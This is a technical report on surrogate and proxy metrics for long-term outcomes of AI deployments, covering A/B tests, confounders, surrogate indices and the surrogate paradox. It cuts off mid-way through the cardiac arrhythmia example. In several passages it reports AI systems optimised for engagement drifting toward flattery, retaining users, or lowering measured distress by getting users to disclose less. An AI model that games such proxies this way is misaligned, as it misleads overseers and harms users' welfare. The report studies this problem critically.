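# Surrogate metrics and surrogate indices for the long-term outcomes of AI deployment

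## What a surrogate metric is and why AI deployments need one

A surrogate metric is an early measurement that stands in for a result available only later. Companies that run AI products depend on surrogate metrics because they change their products much faster than the consequences of each change appear. Suppose a social media company changes the algorithm that decides which posts each person sees first. For a week it shows the new ranking to some users and the old ranking to others, and it counts clicks, likes, comments and return visits. The company mostly wants to know how many people will still open the app every day six months from now, and a week of data cannot settle that. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a daylong workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities, treats this as the standard problem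 of the field. It notes that a similar problem may exist for chatbots when a company changes the language model or its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation).

The late result is the long-term outcome. For the social media company, it is continued use. For a tutoring program, it might be whether students can solve problems unaided next term, and for a chatbot that supports people with depression, whether their symptoms ease. The early measure is the surrogate metric, which people in the industry more often call a "proxy metric".

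### A/B tests, treatment effects and confounders

The week-long comparison is an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to the old version of a product (the control group) or the new one (the treatment group). *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a typical A/B test for a coding assistant, in which the treatment is a new AI model with its accompanying software and the control is the model then in production. The engineers hold everything else constant so that they can attribute any difference in the metrics to the change.

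Such a test estimates the treatment effect, which is the average difference a change makes. If Y(1) is a person's result with the change and Y(0) is the same person's result without it, the treatment effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone. Nobody can observe both results for one person, since each person gets only one version. Random assignment solves this problem because, with enough users, the two groups are alike in everything except the version they received. The control group's average is therefore a good estimate of what the treatment group's average would have been without the change.

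Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) use this method in *CharacterFlywheel* for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For every new model, Meta typically gives each version 10% of traffic for a week, then computes the "lift", which is the treatment group's average divided by the control group's, minus one. If control users chat on 20% of days and treatment users on 21%, the lift is 5%.

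Without the random draw, the comparison can be badly wrong because of confounders, which affect both the early measure and the late outcome. Sigerson and colleagues give free time as an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of an assistant's users have plenty of free time. They open it ten times in their first week, and 60 in every 100 still use it after six months. The other half are busy. They open it twice in their first week, and 20 in every 100 still use it after six months. An analyst who looks at all the users together sees that eight extra early visits go with 40 extra long-term users per hundred. Now the developer adds reminders that bring everybody back eight more times in the first week. Based on the correlation, the analyst predicts that six-month use will rise from 40 per hundred to 80. But the reminders don't give anyone more free time, so if free time accounts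 for the whole correlation, six-month use stays at 40.

An A/B test of the reminders would not have caught this error within the week. It would have measured the eight extra visits correctly, because random assignment makes the two groups comparable. The error comes from predicting six-month use from those visits with a number estimated by comparing different kinds of people.

### How short the tests are

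Typical experiments last between three days and three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues, who cite a 2019 survey of 13 organizations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less. The right length depends on how often people use the product. A social media platform may need less than a week, while a travel site needs much longer to detect a change in booking habits. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. Facebook ran a notifications test for over a year, and Airbnb's tests of pricing algorithms usually take four months.

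Platforms keep tests short mainly because they run so many. Those with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. Booking.com runs more than 25,000, Microsoft about 100,000, and Meta reports hundreds of thousands. If each version under test gets 10% of users, as with Meta's chatbots, and no user can be in two tests at once, a platform can run five two-version tests at a time. That allows 260 tests a year if each lasts one week, but only ten if each lasts six months. Platforms run far more than this by overlapping tests and using smaller groups, but experiments still compete for traffic.

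AI assistants pose a further difficulty because developers soon replace the version being tested. Meta deployed eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month, so a version's six-month result would have arrived after about five newer versions. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports five announced updates to ChatGPT and 92 changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in October 2025 alone.

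Developers therefore decide what to deploy using metrics they can measure within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last step before a ChatGPT update. A small number of users receive the candidate model, and the company reviews their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their usage patterns. At the Chinese video app Kuaishou, which has more than 400 million daily users, engineers tested a new ranking component on 5% of traffic for seven days. *SWIM* (2026) reports that time in the app rose by 0.351% and a seven-day retention measure rose by 0.048%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01% to 0.09%. The engineers treat that retention measure as a key indicator of whether daily use will last. It may well be one, but a seven-day test is too short to confirm it.

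Short-run and long-run effects can differ for ordinary reasons. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study of experiments at Netflix, lists novelty (people try a new thing because it is new), fatigue, and clickbait that disappoints people after they click. Effects commonly grow or shrink over time, but most of the workshop participants thought it rare for an effect to reverse, so that a change that helps in the first week does harm by the sixth month.

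### Forecasting, estimating, rewarding

People use an early metric to forecast who will do well, to estimate what a change will do, or to reward a system for moving the metric. These uses are quite different, and a good deal of confusion comes from offering evidence for one in support of another.

Forecasting needs only a stable correlation. If the people who visit often in their first week are mostly the ones still around in six months, a company can predict next spring's user numbers from this week's visits. Free time leads to both, which helps the forecast because early visits are a sign of free time.

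Estimating is harder because it requires knowing what would happen if the company raised the metric by a particular means. The change must affect the late outcome through the metric. The link between the metric and the outcome must also be the same with and without the change, and the same in the new experiment as in the old data. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) groups these last two requirements together as invariance.

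Using a surrogate metric as a reward requires a more reliable link between the metric and the long-term outcome than other uses do. Developers either train a system to raise the metric or keep only the versions that raise it. Both methods search through many possible behaviours and favour those that raise the metric, so the link has to hold even for behaviours that nobody had in mind when measuring the link.

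One workshop participant gave an example that separates the three uses. A platform finds in its past data that engagement at seven days correlates with engagement at sixty days, and then starts sending users a notification every seven days. Seven-day engagement worked as a forecast before the notifications because it identified the people who would stay. It fails as an estimate of the notifications' effect because many of the new day-seven visits come from people who tapped an alert and have no more use for the product than before. A system rewarded for day-seven visits would probably discover the notifications by itself, since it gets the same reward whether a visitor found something useful or only cleared an alert.

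The development of Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI, involves all three uses. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, revised its system prompt over eight rounds. In each round they tested candidate prompts on real users for about 48 hours and adopted the one that most increased next-day return, if any beat the current prompt. The cumulative gain was 13.2% after they corrected for the luck involved in picking winners. They chose next-day return over the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire on depressive symptoms, because the app logs returns automatically, while surveys burden users and many drop out. They justify this choice by noting that Ash users who engage more also improve more on the PHQ-9. That correlation supports using engagement to forecast improvement, but choosing between prompts requires estimating their effects on depression. The same correlation would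 appear if people who were recovering anyway had more energy for chatting, so it doesn't show whether a prompt that increases next-day return also eases depression.

Direct evidence from the same product shows that a metric used as a reward can go up for the wrong reason. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) compared reward formulas for selecting the chatbot's replies in simulated conversations. Rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95% of the gain in predicted return that a blend of 26 signals achieved. Rewards of this type also made the simulated users write shorter messages. Signs of distress fell too, but only because the users were disclosing less.

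Meta found the same limit with thumbs-up ratings. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that a model predicting thumbs-up agreed well with their main quality score, which they had trained on human annotators' preferences. But they judged it unsuitable as a direct training reward because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common, and training on it would produce more of both. Meta instead used the signal to help rank candidate answers when assembling training data.

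A metric used only to estimate outcomes can still act as a reward. A company that launches only the updates that raise retention is selecting for retention, even if it never trains a model on that metric. The LessWrong essay makes this argument but concedes that each A/B test supplies only one bit of information (launch or do not launch), so the pressure on model behaviour has probably been small so far. Ash suggests how that pressure could grow. In its case, AI agents read the previous round's conversations and drafted the next candidates, and the loop ran eight times, although clinicians reviewed the candidates and a safety check could exclude them.

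### Origins in medicine and economics

The idea of a surrogate comes from clinical trials, where a study that measures whether tumours shrink can be smaller and faster than one that waits for deaths. Under the definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989), an early measure is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. In essence, the surrogate has to capture everything the treatment does to that endpoint. Whether a measure qualifies also depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019 working paper, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) combines several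 early measures into one prediction of the late outcome, using a second set of data that records both early and late results. In a test on a California job-training program, six quarters of data gave estimates close to the effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors (the usual measure of statistical uncertainty) 35% smaller. Athey and colleagues grant that readers may doubt the approach in any single application. They propose a "library" of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results across several studies, so that a new job-training program, say, could use an index already tested on earlier ones.

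## Choosing the long-term outcome and the early measures

A surrogate index predicts a specific long-term outcome, so a company has to choose both the metric and the period over which to measure it. The period is easy to overlook, but it can change the result. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* defines the long-term outcome as a member's average daily result over the 63 days after joining a test. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) ran 30-day tests on a large recommendation system and averaged daily active users (the number of people who use the product on a given day) over the last seven days. Suppose a redesign raises daily use by 9% for two weeks, then has no effect once the novelty wears off. The 63-day average would show a 2% gain, because the increase lasted for 14 of the 63 days, while the average over the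 last seven days would show no gain.

Measuring too early can miss part of the long-term effect. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a change to a social media ranking can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily use. On subscription services, many members decide whether to leave only when their renewal comes up, so a measurement on day 20 of a monthly plan would miss those cancellations.

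### The time gap and the welfare gap

The time gap is the difference between a short-run and a long-run value of the same business metric, such as use over one week and use over six months. The welfare gap is the difference between long-run use and whether the product did the user any good. A surrogate index trained to predict retention can close the time gap, but no amount of data will let it close the welfare gap, because the data don't record how users fared. If some people stay because a product is useful and others because they find it hard to stop using, an accurate index will count both groups in the product's favor.

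It is easy to treat continued use as if it were benefit to the user. Zito and colleagues describe alignment as agreement between a metric and long-term improvement in the user's experience, but then measure it against daily active users. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it puts less weight on time spent or clicks than on whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, on the grounds that returning shows the product is "useful enough to come back to". Returning probably does often show that, but a person may also come back because the first answer didn't work, or because they have stopped doing the task themselves.

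A company could instead make welfare the long-term outcome and measure it directly, but measures of general welfare barely move in experiments. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusion of an earlier workshop with staff from seven platforms that changes to ranking typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 requires about 6,300 survey answers in each group, and an effect of 0.01 requires about 157,000. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about ranking changes meant to encourage "meaningful social interaction" and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the changes and a group that had gone six months without them.

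That result doesn't show that the feed has no effect on well-being. An average can hide a larger effect on a small group, and a test that compares individual users misses effects the ranking has on everyone at once. One platform advised keeping the scope narrow, after finding that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but that general well-being was very hard to raise. By the same reasoning, a specific late outcome, such as next term's unaided test scores, would suit an AI tutor better than a question about satisfaction with life.

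### What the early measures record

Once the outcome is settled, the developer needs measures that are available within the test. The usual candidates are these.

| Early measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and time spent | Attention, for every user and within hours | Whether the attention was worth giving; a long session may be a struggle |
| Return visits | A repeated choice to use the product | Why people came back, and what they got from it |
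| Thumbs up or down | A direct verdict on one answer | The great majority who never press the button; errors the user didn't notice |
| Task completion | Whether the user got the thing they asked for | Whether the result holds up; conversations that have no task |
| Satisfaction surveys | The opinion of a random sample, including quiet users | People who don't reply; benefits or harms the user can't see |
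| Expert quality labels | Accuracy and other faults that users may overlook | Whether this particular user wanted the item |
| Later reversals, such as reopened tickets or undone work | Failures that first looked like successes | Bad work that nobody revisits; reversals also arrive late |

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come closest to asking users directly, but users rarely give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google and found ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Asking for ratings more often may not help. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier work in which frequent requests for feedback lowered satisfaction.

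Behavioural signals are far more plentiful than explicit feedback, but much harder to interpret. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, along with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, which they treat as signs of dissatisfaction. Other actions are ambiguous, since a user may share an answer because it is good or to complain about it. Inaction is ambiguous too, because a satisfied user may not copy the answer, and people rarely copy anything in open-ended chat, as *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes. More time spent can even be a sign of dissatisfaction. At Google, conversations in which the developer sounded unhappy ran to about ten turns, compared with six for happy ones and four for neutral ones.

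Developers might fill the gaps by having a language model judge each conversation. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on this task in 2026, and all were biased towards approval. The most accurate model without special training recognized 89% of the replies that users had received well but only 62% of those they had received badly. A measure this biased would miss many of the failures that developers most need to find.

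Whether a task counts as complete depends on when someone judges it. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which project maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 code contributions generated by Claude Code, and points out that acceptance doesn't show whether quality holds up over the following months. Measuring later reversals partly answers that question. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tracks a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals, and compares it between versions in A/B tests. A longer interval makes the measure more informative but the test slower, so choosing the interval is a smaller version of the problem of choosing when to measure the long-term outcome.

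Surveys reach people who never click on anything, and platforms choose at random who sees the question. But wording matters a great deal. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had trouble getting any answer except 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and YouTube addressed this kind of problem in one survey with options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Because few people answer, platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at 0.2, which is weak.

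### Sensitivity, alignment, gaming and explanation

A useful early measure has to move detectably in a short test (sensitivity) and in the same way as the long-term outcome (alignment). Zito and colleagues measure sensitivity as the share of past tests in which the metric changed by a statistically significant amount, and alignment as the correlation, across tests, between the early effect on the metric and the late effect on the outcome. They plotted 70 metrics from more than 300 tests and found that metrics with higher sensitivity tended to have lower alignment. The early reading of daily active users was the best aligned of all the metrics and the least sensitive.

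A weighted mix of metrics can reduce this trade-off. Zito and colleagues chose a mix that, over the following six months, was 8.5 times as sensitive as the early measurement of daily active users. When the later effect on daily active users was significant, the mix had detected it 72% of the time, compared with 40% for the early measurement. Zito and colleagues still advise trying a larger or longer test before building any proxy, because such a test measures the outcome itself.

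Alignment is the harder property to establish, because testing it requires the same slow, noisy outcome that the early measure is supposed to replace. Provenzano (2026) calls this difficulty circular in *The Noise Is the Signal*. In an archive of 262 tests at the fashion retailer Zalando, only about a tenth of the variation in measured effects on the main business metric reflected real differences between tests, and the rest was chance. Even with 262 tests, a ranking of candidate measures based on such an archive is fairly unreliable.

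A metric's alignment with the long-term outcome can also weaken once people have a reason to push the metric up. Facebook found in 2019 that administrators abroad, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American identity-based pages and groups. Their main tactic was to repost copied material that had already drawn high engagement. Users also report or block content strategically to affect what others see, and some platforms cap the weight of those signals in response. Random surveys are harder for outsiders to game because nobody can volunteer to answer, but the company can still game them by trying different wordings until one gives the answer it wants.

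The last criterion is whether people can explain the measure. Sigerson and colleagues report that the staff who decide on launches often need to know why an index moved, and that they lose trust in an index nobody can explain. There is a statistical reason to use more measures, though. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, treat clicks, page views and session lengths as noisy readings of an unobserved state, such as satisfaction. In their simplest case, the readings have equal and independent noise. If that noise has the same variance as satisfaction, an index built on one reading recovers half of the true long-term effect on average, while four readings recover 80% and nine recover 90%. The gain depends on the errors being independent, and nine versions of "time in the app" share most of their errors. A few measures of different kinds are therefore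 probably better than a long list of similar ones, and they are easier to explain.

### Why the best choice depends on the size of the test

How to trade sensitivity against alignment depends on how many users are in the test. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of an early measure as the correlation between the effect that a test reports on the measure and the true effect on the long-term outcome. It works out as

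quality = A / √(1 + N/V)

A is the alignment, the correlation between the true effects on the measure and on the outcome. N is the variance that chance adds to the test's estimate. It halves when the number of users doubles. V is the variance of the true effects on the measure across tests. In a very large test, N/V is close to zero and quality nearly equals alignment. In a small test, N/V can be so large that even a perfectly aligned measure has low quality.

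The simulations in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) use two metrics. One is the outcome metric itself, measured during the test, with an alignment of 1 and N/V equal to 3,200 divided by the number of users per group. The other is a sensitive proxy with an alignment of 0.8 and N/V equal to 50 divided by the same number. If true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, a metric's quality also determines the chance that its measured effect has the right sign, and so correctly shows whether a change helps or harms.

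| Users per group | Quality: proxy | Quality: outcome metric | Right sign: proxy | Right sign: outcome metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 79% | 66% |
| 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 79% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 79% | 88% |

The proxy is a better guide than the outcome metric up to about 5,550 users per group. Beyond that, the outcome metric is better, and adding users hardly improves the proxy because its remaining errors come from imperfect alignment with the outcome.

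Large tests can even make a proxy more dangerous. Suppose a change produces a few extra clicks but doesn't improve the outcome. A small test will probably miss the extra clicks, but a very large one will detect them, and a company that goes by clicks alone will launch the change. In Chou's simulations, the rate of such false launches rose with the size of the test. Chou therefore recommends a weighted average of the proxy and the outcome metric, with more weight on the outcome metric in larger tests. In a Netflix program of 15 tests, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the outcome metric, the best weights put everything on clicks below about 2 million members per group. Clicks got 52% of the weight at 5 million, the median size, and about 10% at 25 million. At every size in the program, going by clicks alone had a higher expected return than going by plays alone, although the weighted average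 beat both.

These weights come from past tests, so they hold only if the next test is similar. They also don't correct for the gap between the outcome metric and welfare. If the metric is plays, a larger test gives a better estimate of plays but doesn't show how welfare changed.

### When the outcome can stand in for itself

The early reading of the outcome metric is an autosurrogate. In its simplest form, a company takes the two-week effect on viewing, perhaps multiplies it by a conversion factor, and uses the result as its estimate of the two-month effect. The Netflix study uses a slightly richer version. It predicts each member's 63-day average from the first 14 daily values, with a separate weight for each day:

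predicted average = b₀ + b₁Y₁ + b₂Y₂ + … + b₁₄Y₁₄

Y₁ is the member's result on day 1, and the weights come either from the same members' behaviour before the test or from a similar earlier test. The company then compares the average prediction in the treatment and control groups. An autosurrogate is easy to explain, and specialists at the 2026 workshop found it hard to outperform.

Using a short-term version of the long-term outcome as the early measure requires an outcome that people produce nearly every day, or at least every week. Monthly active users, the number of people who use a product at least once in a month, has no obvious one-week version. Somebody who opens an app once a month counts towards the monthly figure but has only about a 23% chance of being counted in any given week. Weekly active users is a different metric, which gives more weight to frequent users.

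Rare purchases cause a similar difficulty. A traveller who books two trips a year has roughly an 8% chance of booking in a given fortnight, so a two-week test records no bookings for most customers. The company has to look for earlier signs of intent, such as searches or saved hotels, and then show that they are aligned with bookings.

Sigerson and colleagues add new products and radical redesigns to the list. These have early readings, but the conversion factor was estimated from people using something else, and much of the early use may be first-week curiosity. The researchers also warn about revenue as an early measure on platforms where earning more now reduces engagement. A company that shows more advertisements can raise its revenue within a week, well before annoyed users leave.

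## Conditions under which an early measure can stand in for a late one

A metric can look good in past tests and still mislead about the next change. Athey and colleagues show that if three assumptions hold, the treatment effect on the surrogate index equals the treatment effect on the long-term outcome. They consider a company with two incomplete datasets.

| | Facts known before the change (X) | Version received (W) | Early measures (S) | Long-term outcome (Y) |
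|---|---|---|---|---|
| New experiment | recorded | recorded | recorded | not yet available |
| Historical data | recorded | not recorded | recorded | recorded |

W equals 1 for a user on the new version and 0 for a user on the old one. The method uses historical data to estimate the long-term outcome, which is missing from the experiment's data.

### The three assumptions

Statisticians write A ⊥ B | C to mean that, among people with the same C, knowing A gives no help in predicting B. The assumption of unconfounded assignment is

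W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, in the experiment.

Among people with the same X, the version a person got must be unrelated to how they would have fared on either version. People with each value of X must also have had some chance of getting each version. An A/B test meets both conditions by design. A gradual rollout can meet them too, if X includes everything that influenced who got the change first.

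The surrogacy assumption is

W ⊥ Y | S, X, in the experiment.

Surrogacy means that if two users have the same history and the same early measures S, the analyst should expect the same long-term outcome for both, even if one is on the new version and the other is on the old. Any effect of the change on that outcome is already reflected in S.

The comparability assumption is

P ⊥ Y | S, X,

where P records which of the two datasets a person belongs to. A user who visits five times in the first week must have the same prospects in last year's data as in this month's experiment. Athey and colleagues add that every combination of S and X in the experiment must also occur in the historical data. The reminder example from the start of the report breaks this condition. Reminders took users with plenty of free time from ten first-week visits to 18, and nobody in the historical data had visited 18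 times, so the analyst had to extend a straight line past the last point.

Surrogacy lets the analyst ignore W when predicting Y, and comparability lets the analyst borrow that prediction from the historical data. An index can fail because comparability fails, even when surrogacy holds. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) simulates such a case, which it calls a stale historical index. The treatment reaches the outcome only through the surrogate, but the link between surrogate and outcome drifts after the historical data end. Similarly, if a subscription service fitted its index before a price rise, the predictions for a new experiment would be off even if surrogacy held in that experiment.

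### Three causal diagrams

Surrogacy is easiest to judge from a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. When the assumption holds, the diagram is a simple chain:

treatment → surrogates → long-term outcome

If a new ranking affects six-month use only by making people visit more often, and no unmeasured factor affects both visits and six-month use, then early visit frequency can stand in for six-month use when estimating the ranking's effect.

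A treatment may also affect the outcome directly, without going through the surrogates. Athey and colleagues give the example of class size, which may affect pupils' adult earnings through non-cognitive skills that test scores don't fully capture. An update to an AI tutor could raise this week's quiz scores but also get students out of the habit of attempting problems alone, which the quizzes wouldn't measure. Of two students with equal quiz scores, the one with the update would then do worse next term. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, point out that nobody can estimate a direct effect like this from the two standard datasets, because neither contains both the treatment W and the outcome Y for the same person. Their method handles some hidden confounders, but it still has to assume that there is no direct effect.

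The remaining diagram keeps the simple chain and adds a hidden cause with one arrow to the surrogates and another to the outcome. This breaks surrogacy even though the treatment still works only through the surrogates. In the reminder example, the hidden cause was free time. It accounted for the whole correlation between first-week visits and six-month use, and the reminders added eight first-week visits for everybody without changing anybody's six-month use.

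Among users with ten first-week visits, those in the control group are people with free time, and 60 in 100 of them stay. Those in the treatment group are busy people whom the reminders pushed from two visits to ten, and 20 in 100 of them stay. Surrogacy fails because the version a person got helps predict the outcome even among people with the same number of visits. The number of visits is a collider, a variable affected by two causes, which here are reminders and free time. Comparing people who have the same value of a collider creates a link between its causes, even when random assignment had made them independent.

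Comparability fails in the same example. In the historical data, 60 in 100 users with ten visits stay. In the experiment, if the two groups are the same size, 40 in 100 stay, because half of the ten-visit users are busy people with reminders. Hung and Chen describe another way a hidden cause can break comparability. In the past, people may have decided for themselves whether to switch a feature on, and the more motivated ones may have switched it on and also done better later. Random assignment removes that link in the experiment, but it remains in the historical data.

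Hidden causes of this sort are hard to avoid in consumer products. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) call the situation "exceedingly commonplace" in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, and they also use free time as their example, for a streaming service.

### Why several early measures help

Athey and colleagues recommend using several early measures, partly because a change can affect the outcome in several ways. An educational program might raise wages by improving mathematics, language and social skills, and an index built on mathematics scores alone would miss the effects of the other two. Another reason is measurement error, since a written exam and an oral exam together leave less bias than either one alone.

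They also give a clickbait example, in which a company wants to know how an advertisement affects purchases and its historical data come from informative advertisements. In those data, people who click often buy, so clicks look like a good surrogate. The new advertisement is clickbait, which attracts clicks without making anybody more interested in the item, so an index built on clicks will predict extra sales that don't happen. If the company adds time spent on the website, the index can account for the new visitors leaving at once.

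An invented example shows how much this might help. Suppose that in the historical data half of the people who click stay on the site for more than a minute, 20% of those who stay make a purchase, and nobody who leaves sooner buys anything. Then 10% of all clickers buy. The clickbait brings 1,000 extra clicks, but only 50 of the new visitors stay for more than a minute. The index built on clicks alone predicts 100 extra purchases, while the one built on clicks and time predicts 10. The true number is zero, so the better index is still wrong, because a few curious people stay and read without intending to buy. Athey and colleagues expect the same benefit in education, where using several tests makes it harder for a program to look good by teaching to one of them.

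*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) separates surrogacy into two requirements: the early measures carry the whole effect, and no hidden cause links them to the outcome. Adding measures makes the first requirement more believable but does less for the second. For example, free time raises clicks, session length and return visits alike, so an index that includes all three can be as confounded as an index with one. It would help to include in X something measured before the change that indicates how much free time a person has, such as hours of use in the previous month.

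### Which assumptions a company can test

With the two standard datasets, a company can check whether the early behaviour in its experiment also occurs in its historical data, but it cannot test surrogacy or comparability. Testing surrogacy requires comparing the late outcomes of treated and untreated people who have the same early measures, and no row of either dataset contains both the treatment W and the late outcome Y. Testing comparability requires comparing late outcomes across the two datasets, and the experiment has none yet.

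Collecting more data of the same kind can't show whether the three independence conditions hold. Athey and colleagues prove that together the conditions have no testable implications in this setup, so they could be true whatever the two datasets look like. In the reminder example, visiting more often might make people stay, or free time might cause both the visits and the staying. The historical correlation and the experiment's eight extra visits would be the same in either case, but the true effect on six-month use would be large in the first and zero in the second.

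A company can run the tests if it has W, S and Y for the same people, as it would after a long-term holdout. Athey and colleagues did this with the California job-training program, using nine years of records. To test surrogacy, they regressed long-run employment on the early measures, the prior facts and an indicator for getting the program, among participants in Riverside, the site of the experiment. If surrogacy holds, the coefficient on that indicator should be zero. To test comparability, they pooled Riverside with the three other sites and used an indicator for being in Riverside instead. The table gives both coefficients in percentage points of employment, with standard errors in brackets. The program's true effect was 6.4 points.

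| Quarters of early data | Effect left over after the surrogates (surrogacy) | Gap between Riverside and the other sites (comparability) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 (1.0) | 0.8 (0.5) |
| 3 | 2.4 (0.9) | −0.6 (0.4) |
| 6 | 0.4 (0.8) | −1.1 (0.4) |
| 12 | −0.4 (0.6) | −1.5 (0.3) |

With one quarter of data, most of the program's effect does not pass through the surrogates. With six quarters, almost all of it does, although the standard error is large enough to allow a direct effect of up to about two points, nearly a third of the total. The data fit the comparability assumption less well. People in Riverside worked about a point less than people elsewhere with the same six-quarter record, and the gap is statistically clear.

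Yet the six-quarter index gave an estimate of 6.1 points, very close to the true value. A gap between sites does not bias the estimate if it is the same for the treatment and control groups, because it lowers both averages equally and disappears when the analyst subtracts one from the other. The method therefore does not need strict comparability, and a failed comparability test is a reason to examine the size and pattern of the gap before discarding the index.

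Companies without long records can run a partial check, which Athey and colleagues also propose, by holding back some of the intermediate data. In a four-week test, an analyst could build an index from the first week's data to predict outcomes in the fourth, then compare the predicted effect with the measured one. Passing this check is some evidence that the index can predict effects at week four, but weaker evidence that it can do so at month six.

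Once the late outcome arrives, the prediction error can be used to test surrogacy and comparability. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) notes that the two assumptions together imply an error of zero, so an error larger than chance would explain means that at least one of them failed. An error of zero doesn't show that both hold, because two violations could cancel out.

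### The surrogate paradox

When these conditions fail, an estimated effect can have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that a treatment can improve a surrogate, and the surrogate can improve the true outcome, while the treatment makes the outcome worse. They named this the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur even with measures that satisfy several of the formal definitions of a surrogate. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) summarizes a related 2013 result by VanderWeele, that a positive association between surrogate and outcome does not in general guarantee that the treatment moves both in the same direction.

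Bibaut and colleagues describe how a change to a streaming service could raise average viewing but lower retention. In an invented example, 90 of every 100 subscribers are loyal and ten are wavering. A new ranking leads each loyal subscriber to watch an extra hour a week and each wavering subscriber to watch half an hour less, so average weekly viewing rises by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85 hours. The extra hour doesn't affect retention, because the loyal subscribers were staying anyway. But the lost half hour leads an extra 4% of wavering subscribers to cancel, so retention across the whole service falls by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 percentage points.

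Suppose that loyal subscribers watch 15 hours a week and renew at a rate of 98%, while wavering subscribers watch five hours and renew at a rate of 78%. Each extra weekly hour is then associated with a two-point higher renewal rate, so an index built from historical data would wrongly predict that retention rises by 1.7 points. If the company could tell from earlier behaviour who was wavering, it could estimate the link separately for each group. It would find that extra hours don't change renewal among loyal subscribers, and that each lost hour lowers renewal by eight points among wavering ones. Together, these estimates correctly predict a fall of 0.4 points.

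*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that Parast and colleagues proved in 2024 are together sufficient to rule out the paradox. First, higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes. Second, for any threshold, the share of people whose surrogate value exceeds it must be at least as large in the treated group as in the control group. Third, among people with the same surrogate value, the treated must do at least as well as the controls.

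A company can check the condition on the whole distribution during the test, without waiting for the late outcome. The streaming example fails this check because all the subscribers in the control group watch at least five hours a week, but only 90% in the treatment group do, even though the average has gone up. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, since the distribution can shift upward while some people move down and others take their place. Checking whether treated people do at least as well at equal values of the surrogate requires observing W and Y together, so the standard data can't be used to check this.

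None of this shows how often the paradox occurs. Chen and colleagues proved that it is possible, and most of the platform specialists at the 2026 workshop thought complete reversals were rare. But when one does happen, an early metric gives no indication of it.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The classic reversal comes from cardiology. People who have had a heart attack often develop extra heartbeats that start too early in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, an effect doctors could see within days on a portable heart monitor, and it seemed reasonable that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration had already approved two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, for some kinds of arrhythmia. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney,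 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking them.

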